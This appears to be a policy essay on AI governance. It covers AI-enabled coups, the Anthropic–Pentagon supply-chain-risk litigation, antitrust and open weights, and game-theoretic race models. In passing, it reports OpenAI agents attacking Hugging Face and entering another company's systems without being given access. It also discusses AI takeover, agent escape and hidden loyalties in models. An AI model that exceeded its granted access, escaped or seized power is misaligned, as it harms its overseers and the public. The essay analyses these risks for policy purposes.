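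Sceptics' best evidence is a 1997 finding by the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Davidson and colleagues can reply that those democracies survived partly because plotters needed so many people's help, and that AI could reduce that need. Narayanan and Kapoor, the critics of licensing, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through the economy over decades and that a capable system has little power until people give it some. If they are right, legislators will have time to respond. But a government may need only one order to give AI power, so it can do so faster than a whole economy can.

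A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters would also face a risk from their own AI. They would have to trust it with military power and could not easily use people to control it, so an AI with goals of its own could take over instead. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but a reckless one might go ahead, and the country could end up ruled by an AI that is worse than a dictator.

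Nobody has a reliable estimate of how likely a small group is to seize power with AI. Several safeguards, such as audits and a second supplier, cost little compared with what they protect and would be useful even if no one attempted a coup.

### Amodei's limits on weapons and surveillance

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei makes a similar argument about government. He worries that an automated drone army could obey illegal orders that trained soldiers would be more likely to refuse, and proposes four limits on the state.

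Fully autonomous weapons, and the systems that coordinate them, would have to respond to court orders, legislation and senior human overseers. A legal review panel or the courts might hold an off switch, or developers might train the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate authority. But an enemy could try to steal the switch, and a plotter could try to persuade the weapons that he was the legitimate authority.

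He would also ban using these weapons inside the country, including by the police, but accepts that a democracy may need them against a foreign invader. The Posse Comitatus Act already restricts using the army for law enforcement, but it has exceptions and does not apply to local police. The ban on domestic use is the easiest of the four limits to enforce, because a drone firing on a crowd would be hard to hide.

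His third proposal concerns data that people share with private companies. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. But agencies can buy similar information from data brokers, who collect it from apps and other sources. Buying millions of records used to be of limited value because nobody could read them all, but an AI system can combine them into a detailed account of each person's life. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, a bill to stop such purchases, passed the House 219 to 199 in April 2024 but did not become law.

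Finally, anyone facing legal or regulatory action would have a right to AI at least as capable as what the government uses in that case. Access alone would not make the two sides equal. If a tax agency spent $10,000 on computing to examine one person's accounts, that person might need to spend as much to respond. The right would also conflict with some safety measures, such as Anthropic's pause on general releases of its newest models. If officials could use those models and defendants could not, either the government would have to do without them in court or Anthropic would have to make exceptions for defendants.

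Amodei says companies need checks too, and compares the danger they pose to that of the East India Company, which took on some functions of a state. He points to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission, but no law requires other developers to have a similar body.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Two of these subjects, autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, had already caused a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026).

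American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. The contract terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two prohibitions.

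On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk, excluding it from military work, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Lin noted that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The department formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the memorandum justifying the designation, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing, "I think we are very close here."

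#### The case for the government

The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that in a democracy, elected leaders and the officials who answer to them decide how to fight a war. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. The Pentagon was asking only for lawful uses, so Congress could still have forbidden the ones that worried Anthropic.

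The government also had practical worries. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. According to Michael, Anthropic suggested that the Pentagon could call for permission when it needed an exception to one of the two limits, which would work badly during a battle.

Lin found weaknesses in this evidence. The CDC had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. Amodei had told the Pentagon that the company did not object to the operation. Anthropic could neither see how the military used Claude nor shut it down once it was running on military systems, so the limits were only promises in a contract.

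#### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI could do with Americans' data. The surveillance argument is strongest where the law permits practices that most people would probably want banned, such as buying personal data from brokers. The company accepted that military decisions belonged to the government and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

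Both sides therefore agreed that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude, but disagreed about whether it could also punish Anthropic for refusing. The company told the court that the measures could cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence contractors and related customers, and reduce its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

On 27 August, Lin ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond before acting. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in the first of the two laws, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. Axios expected the government to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026).

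#### The second ruling

A month later, the government won the case about the other designation. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), two of three D.C. Circuit judges upheld Claude's exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. This law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. According to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the majority decided that Anthropic had manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. On free speech, the judges concluded that the exclusion was a response to Anthropic's refusal of contract terms, not its speech (Reason, *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

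Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law required malicious intent too. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that she had called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach by the government" at the hearing in May.

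The majority's reading could discourage one of the main safeguards against a coup. Davidson and colleagues want AI projects to enforce rules against misuse, and the most direct way is to train models to refuse to help with it. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under this reading the Pentagon could exclude almost any developer. A model that refused only illegal orders should be compatible with "all lawful uses", but a government planning to break the law would not describe its orders as illegal. Congress could fix this by stating that training a model to refuse unlawful orders does not make its developer a supply chain risk.

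Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports that 17 former officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let this and future administrations punish any company that fell out of favour. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

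Anthropic's victory in California left one supply chain risk designation in place. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) advises that contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still face legal risk and disruption unless Anthropic wins its challenge. Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

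The dispute shows that one company can do little to restrain a government. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. Buying from several suppliers protects an army against a hidden loyalty in one model, but it also lets a leader choose the most obedient model. Legal limits, like those Amodei proposed in June, would bind the government whichever company it used.

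### Spreading economic control

Governments could also try to keep control of AI from becoming so concentrated. The main options differ in whose power they reduce and how widely they spread dangerous abilities.

| Measure | Whose power it reduces | Does it spread dangerous capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust enforcement | Dominant companies | Somewhat, if more companies reach the frontier |
| Liability | Developers that cause harm | No |
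| Public computing capacity | Companies that own most of the chips | Somewhat, depending on who may use it |
| Wider access to hosted models | Insiders with exclusive access | Somewhat, but the developer can cut off users |
| Open weights | Developers, and governments that rely on controlling them | Yes, permanently |

**Antitrust enforcement** can stop a dominant company from buying or excluding its rivals, but it is slow. The Justice Department sued Google over its search monopoly in October 2020. In September 2025, the judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser but restricted its exclusive contracts, including those for its Gemini app, and ordered it to share some data with competitors. An AI developer could gain and use a decisive lead before a case that long ended.

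The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has also studied the partnerships between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Anthropic and its investors Amazon and Google. Its staff reported in January 2025 that the deals gave the investors a share of revenue and some rights of control or consultation, and required the developers to spend much of the investment on their investors' computing services. In September 2026 an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories. Axios reported that the investigation was about safety, so it may not address market power. Antitrust agencies answer to the same government that excluded Anthropic, and an administration could threaten a case to make a company cooperate. Antitrust law also makes it risky for companies to agree to slow down together, and licensing can reduce competition.

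**Liability** makes developers pay for the harm they cause. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a product liability case proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, over a teenager's suicide. From 9 December 2026, EU countries must apply new product liability rules that expressly cover software. The threat of a lawsuit may persuade a company to supervise its models and executives more carefully. But it is a weaker deterrent for large companies, which can afford damages that would bankrupt a small one, and it would not deter people who expect to control the courts after a coup.

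**Public computing capacity** lets universities and small companies do research without renting chips from a technology giant. The US National Science Foundation began a pilot programme in 2024, and SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened fully in 2025, has 5,448 Nvidia chips about as powerful as H100s. At 40% of their rated speed, the whole machine would need this long to reach California's threshold for a frontier model:

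10²⁶ ÷ (5,448 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 46 million seconds, or about 17 months

Leading companies would have multiplied their training compute several times by then. A machine of this size is much more useful for testing other people's models than for competing with them. A larger one could compete, but it would give more power to the government that owned it, so an independent body should decide who may use it.

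**Wider access** means letting more people use a model that stays on its developer's computers. Anthropic did this in April 2026 when it gave selected organisations access to Mythos for defensive cybersecurity work. It had also agreed in August 2025 to supply Claude to all three branches of the federal government, which would have given Congress and the courts some of the same tools as the president. But the agreement was with the General Services Administration, an executive agency, which suspended Anthropic's models on its AI platform after Trump's order in February. Legislators and judges who want to use AI as a check on the executive should therefore sign their own contracts.

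**Open weights** prevent a developer from cutting off anyone's access to a model. In July 2024, the US Commerce Department recommended that the government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict them yet. Anyone can study a published model for hidden loyalties, and no president can order a company to withdraw it from every computer, but this also means that no one can order the company to withdraw a terrorist's copy. Publication also doesn't give everyone equal power, since a group with 100,000 chips can run about 1,000 times as many copies as a group with 100. A developer could test a model and wait before publishing it, which would give defenders time to prepare, but the developer would have exclusive access until then.

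## Should law slow AI or constrain who controls it?

Publishing a model's weights takes power away from its developer, but it also makes AI harder to slow down. Legislators who want both slower progress and less concentrated power will sometimes have to decide which matters more.

### The argument for slowing down

The case for slowing AI has three premises:

1. Safety knowledge grows with time, and researchers can now learn a great deal from existing models.
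2. Some of the harm that more capable models might do is irreversible, so nobody could learn from the mistake and try again.
3. Competition keeps companies from taking enough time voluntarily.

If all three are true, a law that slows every competitor should reduce the risk.

Amodei relies mainly on the first premise, because he thinks today's models, unlike those of 2023, are worth studying. He also wants the public to have time to decide how society should use AI. But extra time is less useful if the next generation of models goes wrong in ways that current ones don't, and companies would have to use it for safety work rather than products.

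The second premise is clearly true of human extinction and of published model weights, but less clearly true of the incidents so far. The attack on Hugging Face did little damage and taught companies and regulators a lot, much as investigators learn from plane crashes. The argument for slowing down depends on the possibility that a later accident would leave nobody able to investigate it.

Work on races between countries supports the third premise. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), a race would leave less time for alignment research, divert resources from it, and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on safety. It would also encourage secrecy, which hinders public debate. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a country's security by a formula: its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. By this measure, a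 country that pauses while its rival continues always loses security. But the formula leaves out the danger of an accident, so it describes governments that care only about their relative position. A government that feared losing control of its own AI would have some reason to slow down even if its rival did not.

### The argument for regulating control

Narayanan and Kapoor make the fullest case for the alternative in *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Their argument also has three main premises:

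1. How much harm AI does depends on who deploys it, for what purpose and under what incentives.
2. Governments cannot stop powerful models from spreading for long.
3. Trying to stop them concentrates AI in a few hands, which creates new dangers.

They conclude that the law should hold the people who deploy AI accountable and build resilience, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. For example, they prefer to counter phishing emails with better filters and browser protections rather than with models that refuse to write persuasive messages.

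Narayanan and Kapoor point out that steamboat operators, meatpackers and mining companies once competed by neglecting safety, because other people bore much of the harm. These races ended when regulation made the companies pay for the harm they caused. More recently, the cautious Waymo became the market leader in self-driving cars, while Cruise fell behind after regulators revoked its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that social media turned out differently. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty car, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do.

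AI agents may be closer to social media in this respect, since OpenAI did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face until Hugging Face told it. The attack also weakens the part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that relies on organisations giving AI access to important systems only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. OpenAI's agents got into another company's systems during testing, without anyone giving them access. The essay excludes military AI, where governments have the strongest reasons to race.

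Kapoor and Narayanan defended their position in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson accepted their view that AI would change the job market slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies can release. They reply that a government intervention needs a stronger justification the more of these features it has:

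- It restricts people because of harm that has not happened yet.
- It burdens someone other than the person who would cause the harm.
- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency order.

A waiting period like Amodei's would have the first feature, but it would lack the third if Congress passed it as an ordinary law. Whether it has the second depends on which danger it is meant to prevent. A developer is at most indirectly responsible when a terrorist misuses its model, but it causes the harm itself when its own agents escape. Their objection is therefore much stronger against blocking a release to prevent misuse than against regulating how a company tests its models.

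Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restrictions gain only a few months, because open-weight models follow the leading ones closely. Nuclear weapons require hard-to-get enriched uranium, while the main techniques for building AI are widely known. They would put the effort into helping hospitals, schools and power grid operators find flaws in their own software, and into screening orders for synthetic DNA.

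That reply assumes open models would keep advancing if the leaders slowed down. Some would, but developers that train their models on the leaders' outputs would have less to copy. Resilience also takes time to build. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves complain that the US federal government has done little about it and struggles to coordinate the many organisations involved. A year's delay at the frontier would give a hospital another year to repair its systems, so slowing AI and building resilience are partly complementary.

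### People who want both, and people who want neither

Some people want both to slow AI down and to divide control of it more widely. *In Praise of the Typewriter*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, says the world doesn't need more billionaires or, at least for now, superintelligence. Jayapal's charter plan would pursue both aims in one law by requiring approval for risky systems and limiting what one company can own.

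President Trump rejects a slowdown because he wants the United States to win the race. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that AI is more than just another tool, contrary to Narayanan and Kapoor, and that this makes it even more important not to slow down defences while adversaries improve their attacks, and to keep the technology under American and Western control. People who hold this view care who controls AI, and they object to spreading that control beyond their own side.

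Zvi Mowshowitz defends pacing in *The Pacing of the Frontier* but accepts that it means letting some group of people steer. He admits reasons to worry about that and wants people to look for the best way to do it. He also notes that opponents of pacing expect fairly modest progress even when they call for AI to go fast. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI will change the world over decades or soon build its own successors.

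### How quickly an economy should adopt AI

Economists have tried to work out when slowing AI down is worthwhile. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled an economy with many sectors and a new technology, such as generative AI, that speeds up productivity growth but that people might misuse. In their model, society does not know at first how dangerous the technology is but can learn over time, and companies do not bear all the damage they cause.

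They found that the best path is gradual and usually convex, meaning that adoption starts slowly and then speeds up. For example, the technology might spread to 2% of the economy in the first year, then 6%, 14% and 30%.

A simple calculation shows why waiting helps. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the technology is dangerous, and that a dangerous technology would cause a visible disaster in any given year with a probability of 25%. After four years without a disaster, the chance that it is dangerous falls to:

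(0.2 × 0.75⁴) ÷ (0.2 × 0.75⁴ + 0.8) ≈ 7%

Society can then adopt the technology much more confidently. This works only if people can learn about the danger while few of them use it. If the harm appears only when millions depend on the technology, adopting it slowly also delays learning about the harm.

Acemoglu and Lensman also found that a faster-improving technology calls for slower adoption if its potential damage is large and grows in proportion to its productivity. Suppose a technology produces $100 billion in benefits and has a 30% chance of causing $400 billion in damage. The expected damage is $120 billion, so using the technology makes society $20 billion worse off on average. If its productivity doubles, the benefits and potential damage both double, and the expected loss rises to $40 billion. Higher productivity justifies faster adoption only once people have learned that the risk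 is lower.

Companies left to themselves adopt the technology inefficiently because they ignore some of the damage. According to *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, applying the same regulation to every sector helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* covered an earlier version of the model and reported the tentative conclusion that combining a tax on machine learning with limits in particular sectors might work best.

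This supports Narayanan and Kapoor as much as Amodei. The model is about how fast an economy adopts a technology, and Narayanan and Kapoor also want separate rules for each sector and expect adoption to be slow anyway. One reason, which Cotra and Narayanan discuss in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, is that products such as self-driving cars have to fail in real conditions before their makers can fix them, and people may not want to be the test subjects. But AI companies adopt their own models much faster than hospitals or banks do, as Anthropic's automation index suggests. If AI research is the most dangerous use, a law that slows adoption should start there.

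The model also omits any foreign rival that might go ahead while everyone else waits. Economists and political scientists use models of races to study how competition affects safety.

### A race between two teams

The best-known of these is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. In the simplest version, there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*.

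Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds the rival winning, from 0 if it doesn't care who wins to 1 if it considers the rival's success as bad as a disaster.

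Suppose the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake it, the other team must make up the gap by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. It would then win, with an expected value of about *s* − *d*. If it accepts defeat instead, its expected value is (1 − *e*)*s*. Overtaking is worthwhile when:

*s* − *d* > (1 − *e*)*s*

which simplifies to:

*s* > *d* ÷ *e*

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without giving the other team a reason to overtake it. It therefore chooses *s* = *d*/*e*, or full safety (*s* = 1) if *d*/*e* is more than 1.

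Suppose the lead is 0.3. If *e* is 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it chooses 0.6, and the risk falls to 40%. The other team would then have to cut its safety to 0.3 to win. Winning would be worth 0.3 to it, the same as losing (0.5 × 0.6), so it has nothing to gain. But if the leader raised its safety to 0.8, the other team could win with safety of almost 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it would get by losing.

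| Lead (*d*) | Risk if *e* = 1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 | Risk if *e* = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0% |

The model is more useful for showing which changes would make a race safer or more dangerous than for estimating the risk. Its results are not forecasts, because nobody can measure *d* or *e* for OpenAI or China, and a real race has no single finish line. Narayanan and Kapoor object to estimates of catastrophic risk in general, because there are no similar past events to base them on.

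*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested human players and found that they took more risks when they fell behind in a race. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, people with a greater taste for risk did not behave less safely. Unsafe behaviour also did not differ significantly between a version with a maximum private risk of 60% and one with a maximum of 90%. Players in a laboratory risk much less than a government does, so the result is weak evidence of how leaders would behave when lives were at stake. Still, it suggests that replacing reckless executives with cautious ones might not end a race.

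### The price of a secure lead

A company or country with a large lead can be careful without being overtaken, so someone who cared only about accidents might want to widen that lead. But a leader with no close rivals has more power to abuse, and its success might be a disaster for everyone else even if the AI worked perfectly. *Racing to the Precipice* partly captures this with its enmity parameter, *e*, but leaves out ordinary people, who may have more to fear from the winner than the losing team does.

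A lead may not reduce accidents if the rivals are hostile enough. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe studied a longer race in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. They found that a larger gap reduces the risk when the rivals are on fairly good terms but increases it when they are bitter enemies, according to *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). A desperate country that is far behind may use a dangerous technology before it knows how to control it. American export controls could therefore backfire if they widened the lead over China while making China more hostile.

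Reducing enmity between competitors is better than widening the lead, because it makes the race safer without making anyone more powerful. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. Limits on what the winner can do would also help. A company that knew its rival could not use AI to dominate it would be less worried about losing and have less reason to neglect safety. *Data-centre slowdown*, a column in Mint, suggests that the leaders of AI laboratories race partly because each believes that only they can handle the power well. If so, laws that kept any of them from having that much power would also remove a reason to race.

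A model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) leads to a similar conclusion. Two countries choose between racing and a moratorium, and racing has a 0.85 chance of avoiding disaster. A country gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − *W* if it loses safely and 0 if there is a disaster, where *W* is the size of the winner's advantage. If racing guarantees victory over a country that pauses, a country that breaks the moratorium gets 0.85 on average. If both keep to it and have equal chances of winning, each gets 1 − *W*/2 on average, which is better whenever *W* is less than 0.3. Neither country would then gain by breaking the moratorium, so neither would need to trust the other's good intentions. The practical problem is convincing governments that the winner's advantage is that small.

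### Minimum standards for leaders and followers

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can choose any level of safety. Adding a legal minimum shows why it matters who has to obey the law.

In the race with *d* = 0.3 and *e* = 0.5, the risk was 40%. If a law requires both teams to have a safety level of at least 0.5, the team that is behind can no longer cut its safety below that, so the leader can choose 0.8 and still win. The risk then falls to 20%. With a minimum of 0.7, the leader can choose full safety.

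If the law requires a safety level of 0.8 from the leader and nothing from its rival, the rival wins by choosing a level just below 0.5, and the risk rises to about 50%. In this example, a law that applies only to the leader is worse than no law.

American legislators face both cases, because a federal law can bind OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together but not a Chinese developer, except perhaps through access to chips or the American market. The calculation also suggests that a law should cover companies close behind the frontier. If a spending or compute threshold exempts the second-placed company, the leader will have less room to be careful.

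### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Transparency can make AI less safe in a race, although almost every law and proposal so far has included it, usually to make AI safer. If two teams learn that they are nearly level, each knows that sacrificing a little safety could decide who wins.

Armstrong and colleagues compared three situations. In the first, teams know nobody's capability, including their own, perhaps because they have no idea which methods will work. In the second, each team knows only its own, and in the third, every team knows everyone's. For two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.5, their formulas give these risks:

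| What the teams know | Risk if *e* = 1 | Risk if *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 25% | 0% |
| Only their own | 50% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 52% | 30% |

In both columns, risk is lowest when teams don't know where they stand, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. Whether teams should know about each other depends on how hostile they are. The differences in the last two rows are small, so they are weak grounds for secrecy.

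Emery-Xu and colleagues made the model more realistic by adding luck. The team with the higher score always wins in the original model, but in theirs a higher score only improves the odds, and a parameter they call decisiveness determines how much. A team that is ahead by 0.1 wins 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1 and 88% of the time if it is 20.

They found that sharing information about capabilities makes a race safer than keeping it private, except when the race is highly decisive. In one of their simulations, sharing stopped being safer at a decisiveness of 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65% of the time. Below that level, teams gain little from cutting corners even if they know the race is close, and teams that learn they are far behind often stop trying to win.

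They illustrate this with four historical cases:

| | Small gap | Large gap |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities private | South Africa's nuclear programme: little reaction from rivals | Long-range missiles in the 1950s: dangerous build-up |
| Capabilities public | Space race after Sputnik: faster competition | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty: most countries stayed out of the race |

In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States quickly built up its arsenal. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had only four. Accurate information might have prevented much of this buildup. The four cases fit the theory, but the researchers chose them as illustrations, and each has other explanations. For example, South Africa's small programme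 threatened the superpowers much less than Sputnik did.

Nobody knows how decisive the AI race is. According to the Mint column, a leader would gain only a month or two before others caught up, and the company with the best model often changes. If so, publishing capabilities should make the race safer. But if the first company with full recursive self-improvement pulled permanently ahead, even a tiny lead could decide the race, and news that two companies were level would be dangerous. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that exaggerated claims of rapid progress can also do harm by making a race look more decisive than it is.

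These results are about capabilities, and information about safety practices works differently. If a company publishes a way to contain its agents, a rival can copy it and become safer while losing less speed. A company can also keep a promise more easily when it can check that its rivals are keeping theirs. But the race model suggests that publishing a safety level is not always enough, because a rival that sees how careful the leader is can tell how easy it would be to overtake. Disclosure of safety practices therefore works best alongside a standard that everyone has to meet.

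Some documents contain information about both capabilities and safety practices. METR's November report on how fast Anthropic's models were improving, for instance, could alarm a competitor. A report on whether Anthropic had followed its own security rules would have given rivals less reason to hurry. In a race whose winner would gain a decisive advantage, companies could report their most advanced capabilities only to regulators and publish their safety practices and incidents. But voters would then not know how powerful the unreleased models were, which would help the people who control those models.

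### Conflicts between pace and dispersal

A slowdown can protect the companies that already lead. If the law makes it harder to train a new frontier model but leaves existing ones in use, their owners keep their customers and income while rivals wait for permission. Mint's *Why are AI pioneers suddenly calling to slow down the race?* reports that Rahm Emanuel, a former White House chief of staff, asked whether the big companies wanted government intervention to stifle competition. Karpf's objection to industry-led pacing is similar, and regulatory capture could make the problem worse. Mint adds that countries behind the United States and China, such as India, could come to rely on foreign AI.

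Chinese commentators make the same complaint about the United States. According to Alberto, who writes the newsletter *The Algorithmic Bridge*, the state-run *Global Times* described Amodei's September plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve an American monopoly. Amodei does want tighter export controls, so the accusation has some basis. It will be hard to persuade China to accept a slowdown that it thinks would leave it permanently in second place.

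Slowing only the leaders avoids this because followers can catch up, but it shrinks the lead that lets the leaders be careful.

Dispersing control by publishing weights or breaking up a large company causes the opposite problem, because it adds racers and brings them closer together. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which capability and cutting corners matter equally, every team knows every other team's capability, and each thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as a disaster. The risk of disaster is 67% with two teams and 83% with five. Adding teams generally makes the race more dangerous, but it can make it safer if each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. They recommend encouraging teams to merge, which would concentrate power and might break antitrust law.

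Additional competitors are even more dangerous if a company can cause a disaster without winning the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that teams in this situation invest less in safety, because each bears the full burden of its own caution but shares the benefit with everyone else. The Hugging Face attack was a small example of harm that did not depend on winning.

However, dispersal may also make losing less frightening. In the two-team model, the risk depends only on the ratio of *d* to *e*. Suppose publishing an AI model reduces the lead, *d*, from 0.3 to 0.1. If *e* stays at 0.5, the risk doubles from 40% to 80%. But if wide access to AI stops any winner from dominating the others, and *e* falls below about 0.17, the race becomes safer than before. The race models also leave out defenders, who could use a published AI model to repair their systems. Narayanan and Kapoor favour wider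 access for that reason, but still call the tension between the two aims "inescapable". They cautiously recommend open models and competition, and want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops in unexpected ways.

### Designs that serve both aims

Some rules slow a race without giving anyone more power. Narayanan and Kapoor list several that should help whether AI turns out to be an ordinary technology or a superintelligence, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection, early warning systems and more technical expertise in government. A minimum safety standard can do the same, as long as trailing developers can afford to meet it. A government could help small developers meet the standard by offering them free testing facilities.

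Many internal safeguards against coups, such as requiring several people to approve changes to a model's loyalties, would reassure rivals as well as citizens. These safeguards would reduce *e* only if rivals could verify them, so outside evaluators should have the right to check them and publish the results.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) proposes a bargain in which a follower agrees not to develop a particular dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Similarly, under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries that give up nuclear weapons can get help with nuclear power. For AI, a country might agree not to train models above a certain size in return for the leader's medical and scientific results.

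If the leading country shared the benefits of its AI with a follower that agreed to stop racing, there would be fewer racers, but the leader would still control the most powerful models. The follower would also need some protection in case the leader stopped sharing. Stafford and Trager think such a pact can enforce itself, because each side loses something by breaking it. But when the rewards for being first are high, it works only if the gap between the two countries is neither too small nor too large. The United States and China might therefore have only a limited time to agree on one.
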